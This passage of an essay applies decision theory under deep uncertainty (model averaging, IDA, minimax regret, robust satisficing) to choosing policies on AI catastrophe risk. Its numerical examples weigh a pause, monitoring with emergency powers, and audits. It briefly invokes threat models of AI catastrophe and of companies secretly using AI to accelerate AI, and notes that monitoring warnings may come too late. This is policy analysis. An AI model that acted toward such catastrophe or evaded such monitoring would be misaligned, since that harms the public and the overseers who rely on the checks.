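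But this doesn't always favor waiting. If the rival can take a permanent lead within that year, the risk under graph A is 30% and the expected risk returns to 20%. In that case, the pause is irreversible too. Someone who averages over the graphs can handle both cases by adding the one-year pause to her list of options and averaging it like the others. But two equal averages of 20% give her no reason to think of adding it. She would have to look at the graphs separately to see that she might learn something by waiting a year.

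### Ways to report the disagreement

The most direct remedy is to publish a result for each graph and each policy. For the pause, that takes four numbers, plus the weights, the average, the break-even weight and the value of information. *This Is What We Don't Know* treats the extent of expert disagreement as part of the description of uncertainty. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, found that experts' answers differed, sometimes slightly and sometimes considerably. It suggests that these differences may reveal distinct schools of thought, and that analysts may do better to trace the effect of each judgment separately than to combine the judgments.

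The reports should state probabilities as numbers. Morgan describes an exercise in which members of the executive committee of a US Environmental Protection Agency advisory board assigned probabilities to the words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability that members would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude, and some members called a probability "likely" that others called "not likely". The sentence "A pause is likely to help if graph B is correct" could therefore hide as much as an average does.

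Morgan's interviews include an exercise that helps locate the disagreement. Experts receive cards, each naming one factor, and sort them first by how strongly the factor influences the outcome and then by how much it contributes to the uncertainty. The two orders can differ, since everyone may agree that computing power strongly affects AI progress and also agree roughly on how much computing power there will be, which puts it high on influence and low on uncertainty. A third sort, by whether learning about the factor could change which policy is best, would be useful for making a decision. In the pause example, the rival's reaction would rank near the top of that sort.

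A second kind of report lists the effects that the evidence allows, without weighting them. Marloes Maathuis, Markus Kalisch and Peter Bühlmann developed a method for this in 2009 called IDA, short for "intervention calculus when the DAG is absent" (a DAG is a causal graph without loops). It first uses passive data to find a group of observationally equivalent graphs. For each graph, it identifies the parents of X, the variable that a policy would set, and fits a linear regression of the outcome on X and those parents. The coefficient on X is the effect under that graph. If the outcome is a parent of X, the effect is zero.

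In Ni's example, a chain, a fork and a reversed chain all fit the same data. In the chain X → Y → W, with b = 2 and c = 3, X has no parents, so a regression of W on X alone gives an effect of 6. In the fork and the reversed chain, Y is a parent of X, so the regression also includes Y. X then adds no information about W, and the effect is 0. Averaging the three effects with equal weights gives 2, which is not the effect under any of the graphs.

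When there are too many graphs to list, a faster version of IDA considers only the possible sets of parents for X. Here there are two, so it returns 6 and 0. It finds the same distinct effects but doesn't record how many graphs produce each one, which matters little unless the analyst wants to weight graphs equally. A cautious analyst can use the effect closest to zero as a lower bound on the size of the true effect. Here that bound is zero, so the data alone can't show that changing X would have any effect.

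IDA needs plentiful data, linear relationships and no hidden common causes, so nobody can run it on AI catastrophe. But it is still useful to list the effect under each graph, as IDA does. For the pause, the effects are +10 and −10 points, so the graphs disagree about the sign. For the treaty that ends the race in the first section's example, the effects are −4.5 points under the chain and 0 under the fork. If the treaty has no other drawbacks, a policymaker can sign it without knowing which graph is right, because it doesn't raise the risk under either. An average would show only a reduction of 2.25 points, which doesn't rule out an increase under one of the graphs.

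### Agreement on the ranking of policies

Jackson and colleagues favor averaging the results of several models of AI risk, and they also want analysts to look at where the models differ. They favor using more than one model partly because different questions need different models. Deciding whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold calls for a model that is clear near the threshold, while choosing between safety measures calls for one that gets the causal pathways right. They also think that comparing models with different structures may be the most defensible approach when uncertainty is deep. Analysts should become more confident in the estimates if they converge, and can learn which structural assumptions matter most if they diverge.

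The case for averaging rests partly on its record elsewhere. In weather forecasting, Bayesian model averaging has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower prediction ranges than the unprocessed collection of forecasts. But forecasters can check their weights against the weather every day, and nobody can do the same for AI catastrophe. The comparison therefore supports the method more than any particular weights. Agreement among models is also weaker evidence if they borrow assumptions from one another.

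Their most useful suggestion for decisions is that models may not need to agree on the size of the risk, as long as they rank the interventions in the same order. If the risk is 2% under one graph and 60% under another, but outside audits reduce it more than staff training under both, a policymaker who can afford only one of the two knows to choose audits. The graphs don't agree about the pause, which ranks below carrying on under graph A and above it under graph B.

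The test works only if doing nothing is one of the options ranked. Three interventions might lower the risk by 5, 3 and 1 points under one graph, and raise it by 1, 3 and 5 points under another. Their order is the same under both graphs, but under the second, doing nothing is better than all three. A ranking also omits the size of each effect, so it can't show whether the best intervention is worth its cost unless the analyst has already counted that cost.

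Jackson and colleagues add that how strong the evidence for a model must be depends on how the model is used. Rough estimates of the direction of an effect may be enough to rank safety measures, while enforcing a limit on risk may require upper-end estimates. In the pause example, a regulator with a 25% limit would approve the pause based on the average risk of 20%, even though the risk is 30% if graph A is right. Jackson and colleagues leave open how analysts should combine models that diverge and explain the result to policymakers.

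### Readers who pick the graph they like

Publishing separate results has the opposite fault, because people can quote only the result that suits them. A developer that wants to carry on can quote the 30% from graph A, and a campaigner for a pause can quote the 10% from graph B, and both quotations are accurate. An average makes this harder because anyone who dislikes the answer has to argue about the weights.

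Displaying graphs side by side can also make them look equally credible. A graph that nine out of ten specialists reject for good reasons still takes up as much of the page as its rival. Morgan's advice to include every major perspective makes this more likely. He limits it to "responsible" expert judgments, but someone has to decide which those are.

Separate results also become unmanageable as the number of graphs grows. Six graphs, four policies and three definitions of catastrophe produce 72 estimates, and a busy reader will look for one that suits her. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, which concerns forecasts of patient survival, argues for combining experts because a larger model often needs a single distribution as an input, and because keeping every expert separate increases the number of scenarios decision-makers have to consider. It adds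 that groups tend to do better than the average individual in such exercises. This is a good argument for pooling experts who share a graph and differ over its numbers. It is less persuasive for A and B, because the pooled figure removes the fact a policymaker would most want to know.

An analyst can reduce both faults by grouping the graphs according to which policy they favor, pooling within each group, and publishing the groups' results next to the overall average and its weights. This might condense the 72 estimates into a few rows. The analyst should also publish the break-even weight. Anyone who quotes only graph A's 30% as a case against the pause would then have to argue that graph A deserves a weight above 50%, or above 40% if the pause also has drawbacks as bad as two points of risk.

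## Choosing policies that hold up under every graph

If a policymaker has results for each graph but no weighting of the graphs that everyone will accept, she can look for a policy that does acceptably whichever graph is right. Planners in climate policy and water supply have used this approach for more than twenty years in situations they call "deep uncertainty".

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) calls uncertainty deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, which models describe how the future will unfold, what probabilities to put into them, or how to value the outcomes. AI catastrophe meets all three conditions. The definition also covers groups whose members are each confident but disagree. The 11 concerned experts and 11 skeptics in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* mostly had definite views, but a government advised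 by all 22 would still face deep uncertainty.

These planners accept averaging when the risks are well understood, but they object to basing advice on forecasts when the risks aren't. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that such advice can often undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions.

### How Robust Decision Making works

Robust Decision Making is a procedure that Lempert and others developed at RAND, an American research organization. *Tough enough* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) illustrates it with an early study by David Robalino and Lempert, which asked whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-efficient technology.

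The work starts with four lists: the available policies, the uncertain factors that none of the participants control, the models that connect policies to results, and the measures for judging those results. Robalino and Lempert compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two. Their model simulated a varied population whose energy choices affected the economy, which then affected later choices. Evidence fixed some of the inputs, such as the preindustrial level of carbon dioxide in the air, but gave only a range for others.

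Next, a computer runs every policy through many possible futures. The carbon study had far too many combinations of inputs to try them all, so a search program picked 1,611 to represent the rest. The analysts then varied the five inputs that mattered most.

They scored each policy in each future by its regret, which is how much worse it does than the best available policy in the same future:

Regret(policy, future) = best performance of any policy in that future − performance of this policy

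If performance is measured as a risk, a policy's regret is its risk minus the lowest risk that any policy achieves. Lempert and colleagues also use relative regret, which is regret divided by the best performance, because falling $100 short matters more when the best strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1,000,000.

The analysts then look for what the futures with high regret have in common. In Robalino and Lempert's study, the combined policy could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences varied and if new technologies either became cheaper at scale or users learned something from them. Robalino and Lempert used probabilities only at this stage, to find how likely those conditions and severe climate damage had to be before the combined policy was the better choice. This is the same break-even weight calculation as before, but with two unknowns.

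Last, the participants revise the policies and repeat the analysis. They also search the futures they left out for cases that would overturn their conclusion. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a process in which participants set objectives, interpret the results with experts, and then reconsider their choices and objectives. The revised policies are often adaptive, meaning they specify what to watch for and what to do if it happens. When Lempert and colleagues tried the method on sustainable development over the twenty-first century, they found no fixed strategy that was robust, so they turned to strategies that could change course. The one they chose still did badly in some futures.

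The search for failures can also start from a target. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes a simplified study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The target was a 95% chance of meeting all demand for water in any given year. The researchers worked backwards to find the combinations of temperature and rainfall at which the existing reservoirs would miss this target. Climate scientists then only had to judge how likely conditions were to be too dry, which is easier than forecasting the region's whole climate. The drawback is that "too dry" covers both slight and severe shortages.

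When the causal graph is uncertain, the most important choice is what to vary. Running one graph a thousand times with different parameters can miss everything that depends on an arrow the graph doesn't have. Lempert and colleagues say that the futures considered often need to include different structures, but that exploring structures is harder to automate than exploring parameters.

### Three policies under two graphs

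In the pause example, a pause raises the risk under graph A and lowers it under graph B. Suppose the policymaker has a third option, in which governments monitor the leading developers and prepare emergency powers to stop them if danger signs appear. With this option, the risk is 18% under graph A and 15% under graph B.

| Policy | Risk under A | Risk under B | Regret under A | Regret under B | Largest regret |
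|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 20% | 20% | 2 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Pause | 30% | 10% | 12 points | 0 | 12 points |
| Monitor and prepare | 18% | 15% | 0 | 5 points | 5 points |

The policymaker can rule out continuing, because monitoring has a lower risk under both graphs. To choose between monitoring and a pause without weighting the graphs, she could use the minimax regret rule, which selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The rule selects monitoring, because monitoring is 5 points worse than a pause if graph B is right, while a pause is 12 points worse than monitoring if graph A is right.

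Averaging with equal weights also selects monitoring, which has an average risk of 16.5%, compared with 20% for a pause. If graph B has weight q, the average risk in percent is 30 − 20q for a pause and 18 − 3q for monitoring, so averaging selects the pause once q exceeds 12/17, or about 0.71. Minimax regret still selects monitoring, because the rule doesn't use q. If the evidence supports a weight of 90% on graph B, that choice adds 3.3 percentage points to the average risk. Minimax regret is therefore attractive to someone who can't defend any weight, but it adds avoidable risk if they can defend a high weight on graph B.

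A hedge like monitoring also reduces the value of finding out which graph is right. If the graphs are weighted equally, perfect information would lower the average risk from 16.5% to 14%, a gain of 2.5 percentage points. Without the option of monitoring, the gain would be 5 points.

The policymaker could instead set a limit on the risk itself. If the risk must stay at or below 19% under both graphs, only monitoring qualifies. If the limit is 17%, no policy qualifies, and she has to accept a higher limit or improve one of the policies. Monitoring exceeds the 17% limit by one percentage point under graph A, so she might seek an agreement with the rival developer that lowers the risk by that much. The policy would then depend on another guess about how the rival behaves, which she would need to test in the same way.

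Some rules lie between averaging and the worst case. Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, takes a range of weights and scores each policy by its worst average within that range. If graph B's weight could be anything from 30% to 70%, the worst average risk is 24% for a pause and 17.1% for monitoring. A single weight gives ordinary averaging, and a range from 0 to 100% gives the plain worst case. Smooth ambiguity aversion keeps one set of weights but makes bad results count for more, for instance by squaring each graph's risk before averaging. In the example, this raises the weight that graph B needs before a pause is better from 0.71 to 0.82. Helgeson points out that rules of this kind take the list of options and possible states as given. The policymaker couldn't have used them to come up with monitoring as an option.

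### Whether counting graphs brings the weights back

Setting a limit and looking for policies that stay within it is a form of robust satisficing. In *What Makes A Good Decision*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) describe it as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that produces one in the widest set of circumstances. With the 19% limit, monitoring is good enough under two graphs, a pause under one, and continuing under neither.

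Robust satisficing is appealing because a policy that is best on someone's best-guess probabilities may be disastrous on other probabilities that the evidence also allows. But Mogensen and Thorstad question whether it avoids probabilities. To find the widest set of circumstances, one has to measure how wide each set is, and counting graphs treats them all as equally important. This gives the same result as assigning each graph a weight of 50% and scoring a policy 1 if it meets the limit and 0 if it doesn't. Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues acknowledged this equivalence in 1972, when they proposed an early measure of robustness.

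A defender could instead apply the limit to average risks and measure the range of weights under which each policy passes. With a 17% limit, monitoring passes if graph B's weight is at least one-third, and a pause passes if that weight is at least 65%. If every weight from 0 to 100% is allowed, monitoring passes over 67% of the range and a pause over 35%. But treating equal stretches of the range as equally important looks like putting a probability distribution on the weights. The statistician Leonard Savage objected that this second layer of probability reduces to the first. If every weight from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the average weight is 50%, so the policymaker has a precise weight.

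Mogensen and Thorstad reply that a measure of this kind is a probability only if exactly one of the things being measured is true. Some philosophers, including James Joyce, think that when evidence is thin, even a perfectly rational person would hold a range of probabilities, none of which is the correct one. If so, the share of the range over which a policy passes is not the probability of anything. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade. Writers on Robust Decision Making often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist.

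They find the objection harder to answer when the things being counted are possible states of the world, because exactly one of those is real. Counting rival causal graphs raises much the same problem. If two graphs contradict each other, at most one is right, so a policymaker who counts them is in effect giving them equal weights.

This objection doesn't matter if a policy passes under every graph, because it then passes however the graphs are weighted. With the 19% limit, monitoring is acceptable both to someone certain of graph A and to someone certain of graph B. The objection becomes serious when no policy passes under every graph. With the 17% limit, monitoring and a pause each pass only under graph B, so choosing between them takes more than counting the graphs under which each passes.

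### Why settle for good enough

The other challenge in *Tough enough* is that robustness alone doesn't explain why a policymaker should settle for a policy that is good enough. They could instead choose whichever policy is *best* under the most graphs, or over the widest range of probabilities. Martin Starr proposed a rule like this in 1966, and Lempert has named it as an inspiration for his own approach.

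Mogensen and Thorstad answer with an analogy to elections, in which each set of probabilities that the evidence allows is a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter supports only one policy, as in most national elections. Robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. If 60% of voters prefer a mix of carbon tax and subsidy, and 40% prefer the tax alone, the mix wins under Starr's rule. But if the ballot lists two versions of the mix and its supporters split evenly, the tax wins by 40% to 30% to 30%, although nobody has changed their mind. Approval voting mostly avoids this problem, because people who accept one version will usually accept the other. The problem would be worse for policies than for politicians, since anyone can divide a pause into a six-month pause and a seven-month pause.

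But this defense requires the standard for "good enough" to stay fixed when the list of options changes. Regret doesn't meet that condition, although Lempert and colleagues define a robust strategy as one with small regret. If we leave monitoring aside and assume that a pause carries a risk of 29% under graph A instead of 30%, the pause's largest regret is nine points and that of continuing is 10, so minimax regret selects the pause. Somebody then suggests moving all research to a single state laboratory, with a risk of 17% under graph A and 30% under graph B. Its largest regret is 20 points, so the policymaker rejects it. But adding this option raises the pause's largest regret to 12 points, so she now chooses to continue.

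Lempert and colleagues defend regret because decision-makers want strategies that won't look foolish afterwards compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this less important than avoiding such reversals. They also argue that a catastrophe need not be much worse than the best available outcome. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. Similarly, if every AI policy carried a 60% risk, each would have zero regret, and a report that gave only regrets would leave out the danger.

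A fixed limit has the opposite weakness. With a limit of 9%, every policy in the table fails under both graphs, so the policymaker has no reason under this rule to prefer a 10% risk to a 30% one. If she raises the limit until at least one policy can meet it, the limit again depends on the list of options. With a limit of 25%, continuing and monitoring both pass under both graphs. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest handling such ties by treating the limit as a minimum requirement and ruling out any policy that another one beats in every case, which eliminates continuing. They concede that approval voting may not be the best system either, since some other voting methods need no limit.

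Experience can't settle which rule is best because, as Mogensen and Thorstad point out, nobody has yet seen the long-run results of policies chosen this way.

### The list and the limit as hidden weights

A policymaker who avoids stating weights still has to choose which graphs to list and where to set the limit, and these choices can decide the result. With a limit of 14%, a pause wins because it passes under graph B and no other policy passes under either graph. At 19%, monitoring wins, and at 25%, every policy except a pause passes under both graphs. Someone who wanted a pause could therefore get one by arguing for a strict limit, without claiming that graph B is likely.

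Adding a graph can have a larger effect. Suppose a critic proposes graph C, in which a government abuses its emergency powers to take over the leading developer and race ahead in secret. Under graph C, monitoring carries a risk of 35%, while continuing and pausing carry 20% each. The largest regrets are now 10 points for continuing, 12 for a pause and 15 for monitoring, so continuing is now the minimax regret choice. If the policymaker had instead averaged the risks, with graphs A and B equally likely, she would have given up monitoring only if she gave graph C a weight of at least about 19%. Under minimax regret, adding graph C to the list was enough to change her choice, whatever its weight.

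Lempert and colleagues note that Savage, whose version of the rule they build on, found that it can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters and that it ignores how many people hold each view. They still advise analysts to include doubtful futures, because an omitted one may occur. This is sound advice for finding where a policy fails, but it becomes dangerous if the analyst then applies a worst-case rule mechanically to every future on the list. Lempert and colleagues recommend re-examining any future that turns out to be decisive and removing it if it proves implausible, which requires a judgment about probability.

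If the set includes two versions of graph B, a counting rule counts that graph twice, much as several versions of Carlsmith's chain gained extra weight in an average. Minimax regret avoids this problem because the copies leave the largest regret unchanged.

More usefully, the analysis shows what each policy depends on. Monitoring is the best of the three unless graph B deserves a weight above 71% or governments are quite likely to abuse the powers. People who would never agree on a probability of catastrophe may be able to argue productively about whether either condition holds.

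### Attempts to apply the method to AI

In 2023 Max Reddel proposed using these methods for AI governance in a series called *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*. He planned to simulate governments, companies, campaigners and users as agents with their own aims. A computer would find the futures in which policies did worst, search for combinations of measures that did well in them, and test those combinations in tens of thousands of other futures. The model would track several outcomes instead of a single probability of doom, and identify policies that couldn't be improved on one outcome without getting worse on another. Policymakers would then choose among them.

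Reddel described how to build such a model but did not run one, and he said at the time that nobody else had either. No full analysis of this kind for AI catastrophe appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. The plan would also need more than one simulation model. If the only model is built so that developers slow down after a warning, a policymaker will learn very little from tens of thousands of runs about Soares's world, where they don't.

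Recent work shares the concern about deep uncertainty more than the method of looking for policies that hold up under every graph. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that AI regulators face deep uncertainty and should be able to act early and adapt their rules as conditions change. It adds that the case for acting can weaken as evidence accumulates. A lockdown works best before a disease has spread, when the least is known about it, and early action may likewise work best for an AI system whose failures cascade through other systems.

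A serious worry about monitoring is that the warning may come too late. Suppose that under graph B this happens in half of cases, and the risk in those cases is 20%, the same as if everyone had continued. Monitoring then carries a 17.5% risk under graph B instead of 15%. Its largest regret rises to 7.5 points, which is still the lowest of the three policies, but a pause becomes better on average once graph B's weight passes 62%.

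There is also no agreed source for the limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on the most advanced AI systems, and lists setting risk criteria and deciding which risks to accept among the areas with unsolved problems. Until somebody settles how much risk is acceptable, an analyst should report which policies pass at each of several limits.

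A first attempt could use a table like the one for the pause instead of a simulation. The columns would be Carlsmith's chain, Soares's ruin by default and the other proposed structures, and people who believe in each structure would fill in its column. Their answers would still be guesses, but they would show whether any policy does tolerably under every structure.

### Measures that both optimists and pessimists accept

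Narayanan and Kapoor arrived at a similar approach without a formal model. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they say defenses against one possible future of AI could make another more dangerous. They prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They mainly recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to cope with developments nobody foresaw.

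Some of the measures they list, such as early-warning systems, AI incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, would help on almost any view of AI risk. Others depend on their view that AI will spread slowly and people will keep control of it. They would encourage competition and the open release of models, though they acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and staying ready to change course. They oppose nonproliferation, which would restrict who can build or obtain powerful AI, because it would concentrate the technology in a few places where a single failure could do great damage.

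Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with members of the *AI 2027* team. They still disagreed about how likely AI is to become superintelligent within a few years. But they agreed that alignment remains unsolved, that companies should be transparent and accept audits, and that governments need the capacity to keep track of the industry. They also agreed that AI systems should not control critical systems or make important decisions on their own, and that governments should watch for a company secretly using AI to rapidly improve its own AI.

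The agreement is valuable because these people hold very different causal graphs. However, a measure that everyone accepts need only be better than doing nothing under each graph. Robust satisficing is a stricter standard because the result must be good enough under each graph.

The difference is large under the most pessimistic graph. In the earlier six-step illustration of Soares's view, the risk was 74%. Audits and reporting might help staff notice warning signs and managers recognize a fake solution. If these measures raised the chance of success at each of those two steps from 80% to 90%, the risk would fall to 67%. In the illustration of slow diffusion, the risk was 4%. If the same measures cut the chance that human control fails from 25% to 20%, the risk would fall to 3.2%. The measures help in both cases, but almost everyone would still consider a 67% risk of catastrophe unacceptable.

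Suppose the alternative to these shared measures is an international halt to the most advanced AI research. The halt lowers the risk to 30% under ruin by default, leaves it at 4% under slow diffusion, and in both cases gives up benefits worth 10 points of risk, so its total loss is 40 points under the first graph and 14 under the second. If the shared measures give up no benefits, their largest regret is 27 points and the halt's is 11. Minimax regret therefore selects the halt no matter how unlikely ruin by default is, while averaging selects it only if that graph has a weight above about 29%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the minimax result, and they could fairly object that the rule bases the policy on the most frightening graph on the list.

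Lempert and colleagues accept that robustness doesn't suit everyone. People who find their present position intolerable may reasonably prefer a strategy that pays off in only a few futures, like an entrepreneur who risks everything on one product. Similarly, a policy that does tolerably well in most futures has little appeal to someone who thinks most futures end in catastrophe by default.

Such a person still has a reason to support the shared measures, because most of them produce information. Audits, incident reports and better-informed governments make it easier to discover whether warnings lead to corrections, which is the main point on which Soares and Carlsmith differ. But this knowledge reduces the risk only if it arrives before the first irreversible failure and somebody has the authority to act on it.
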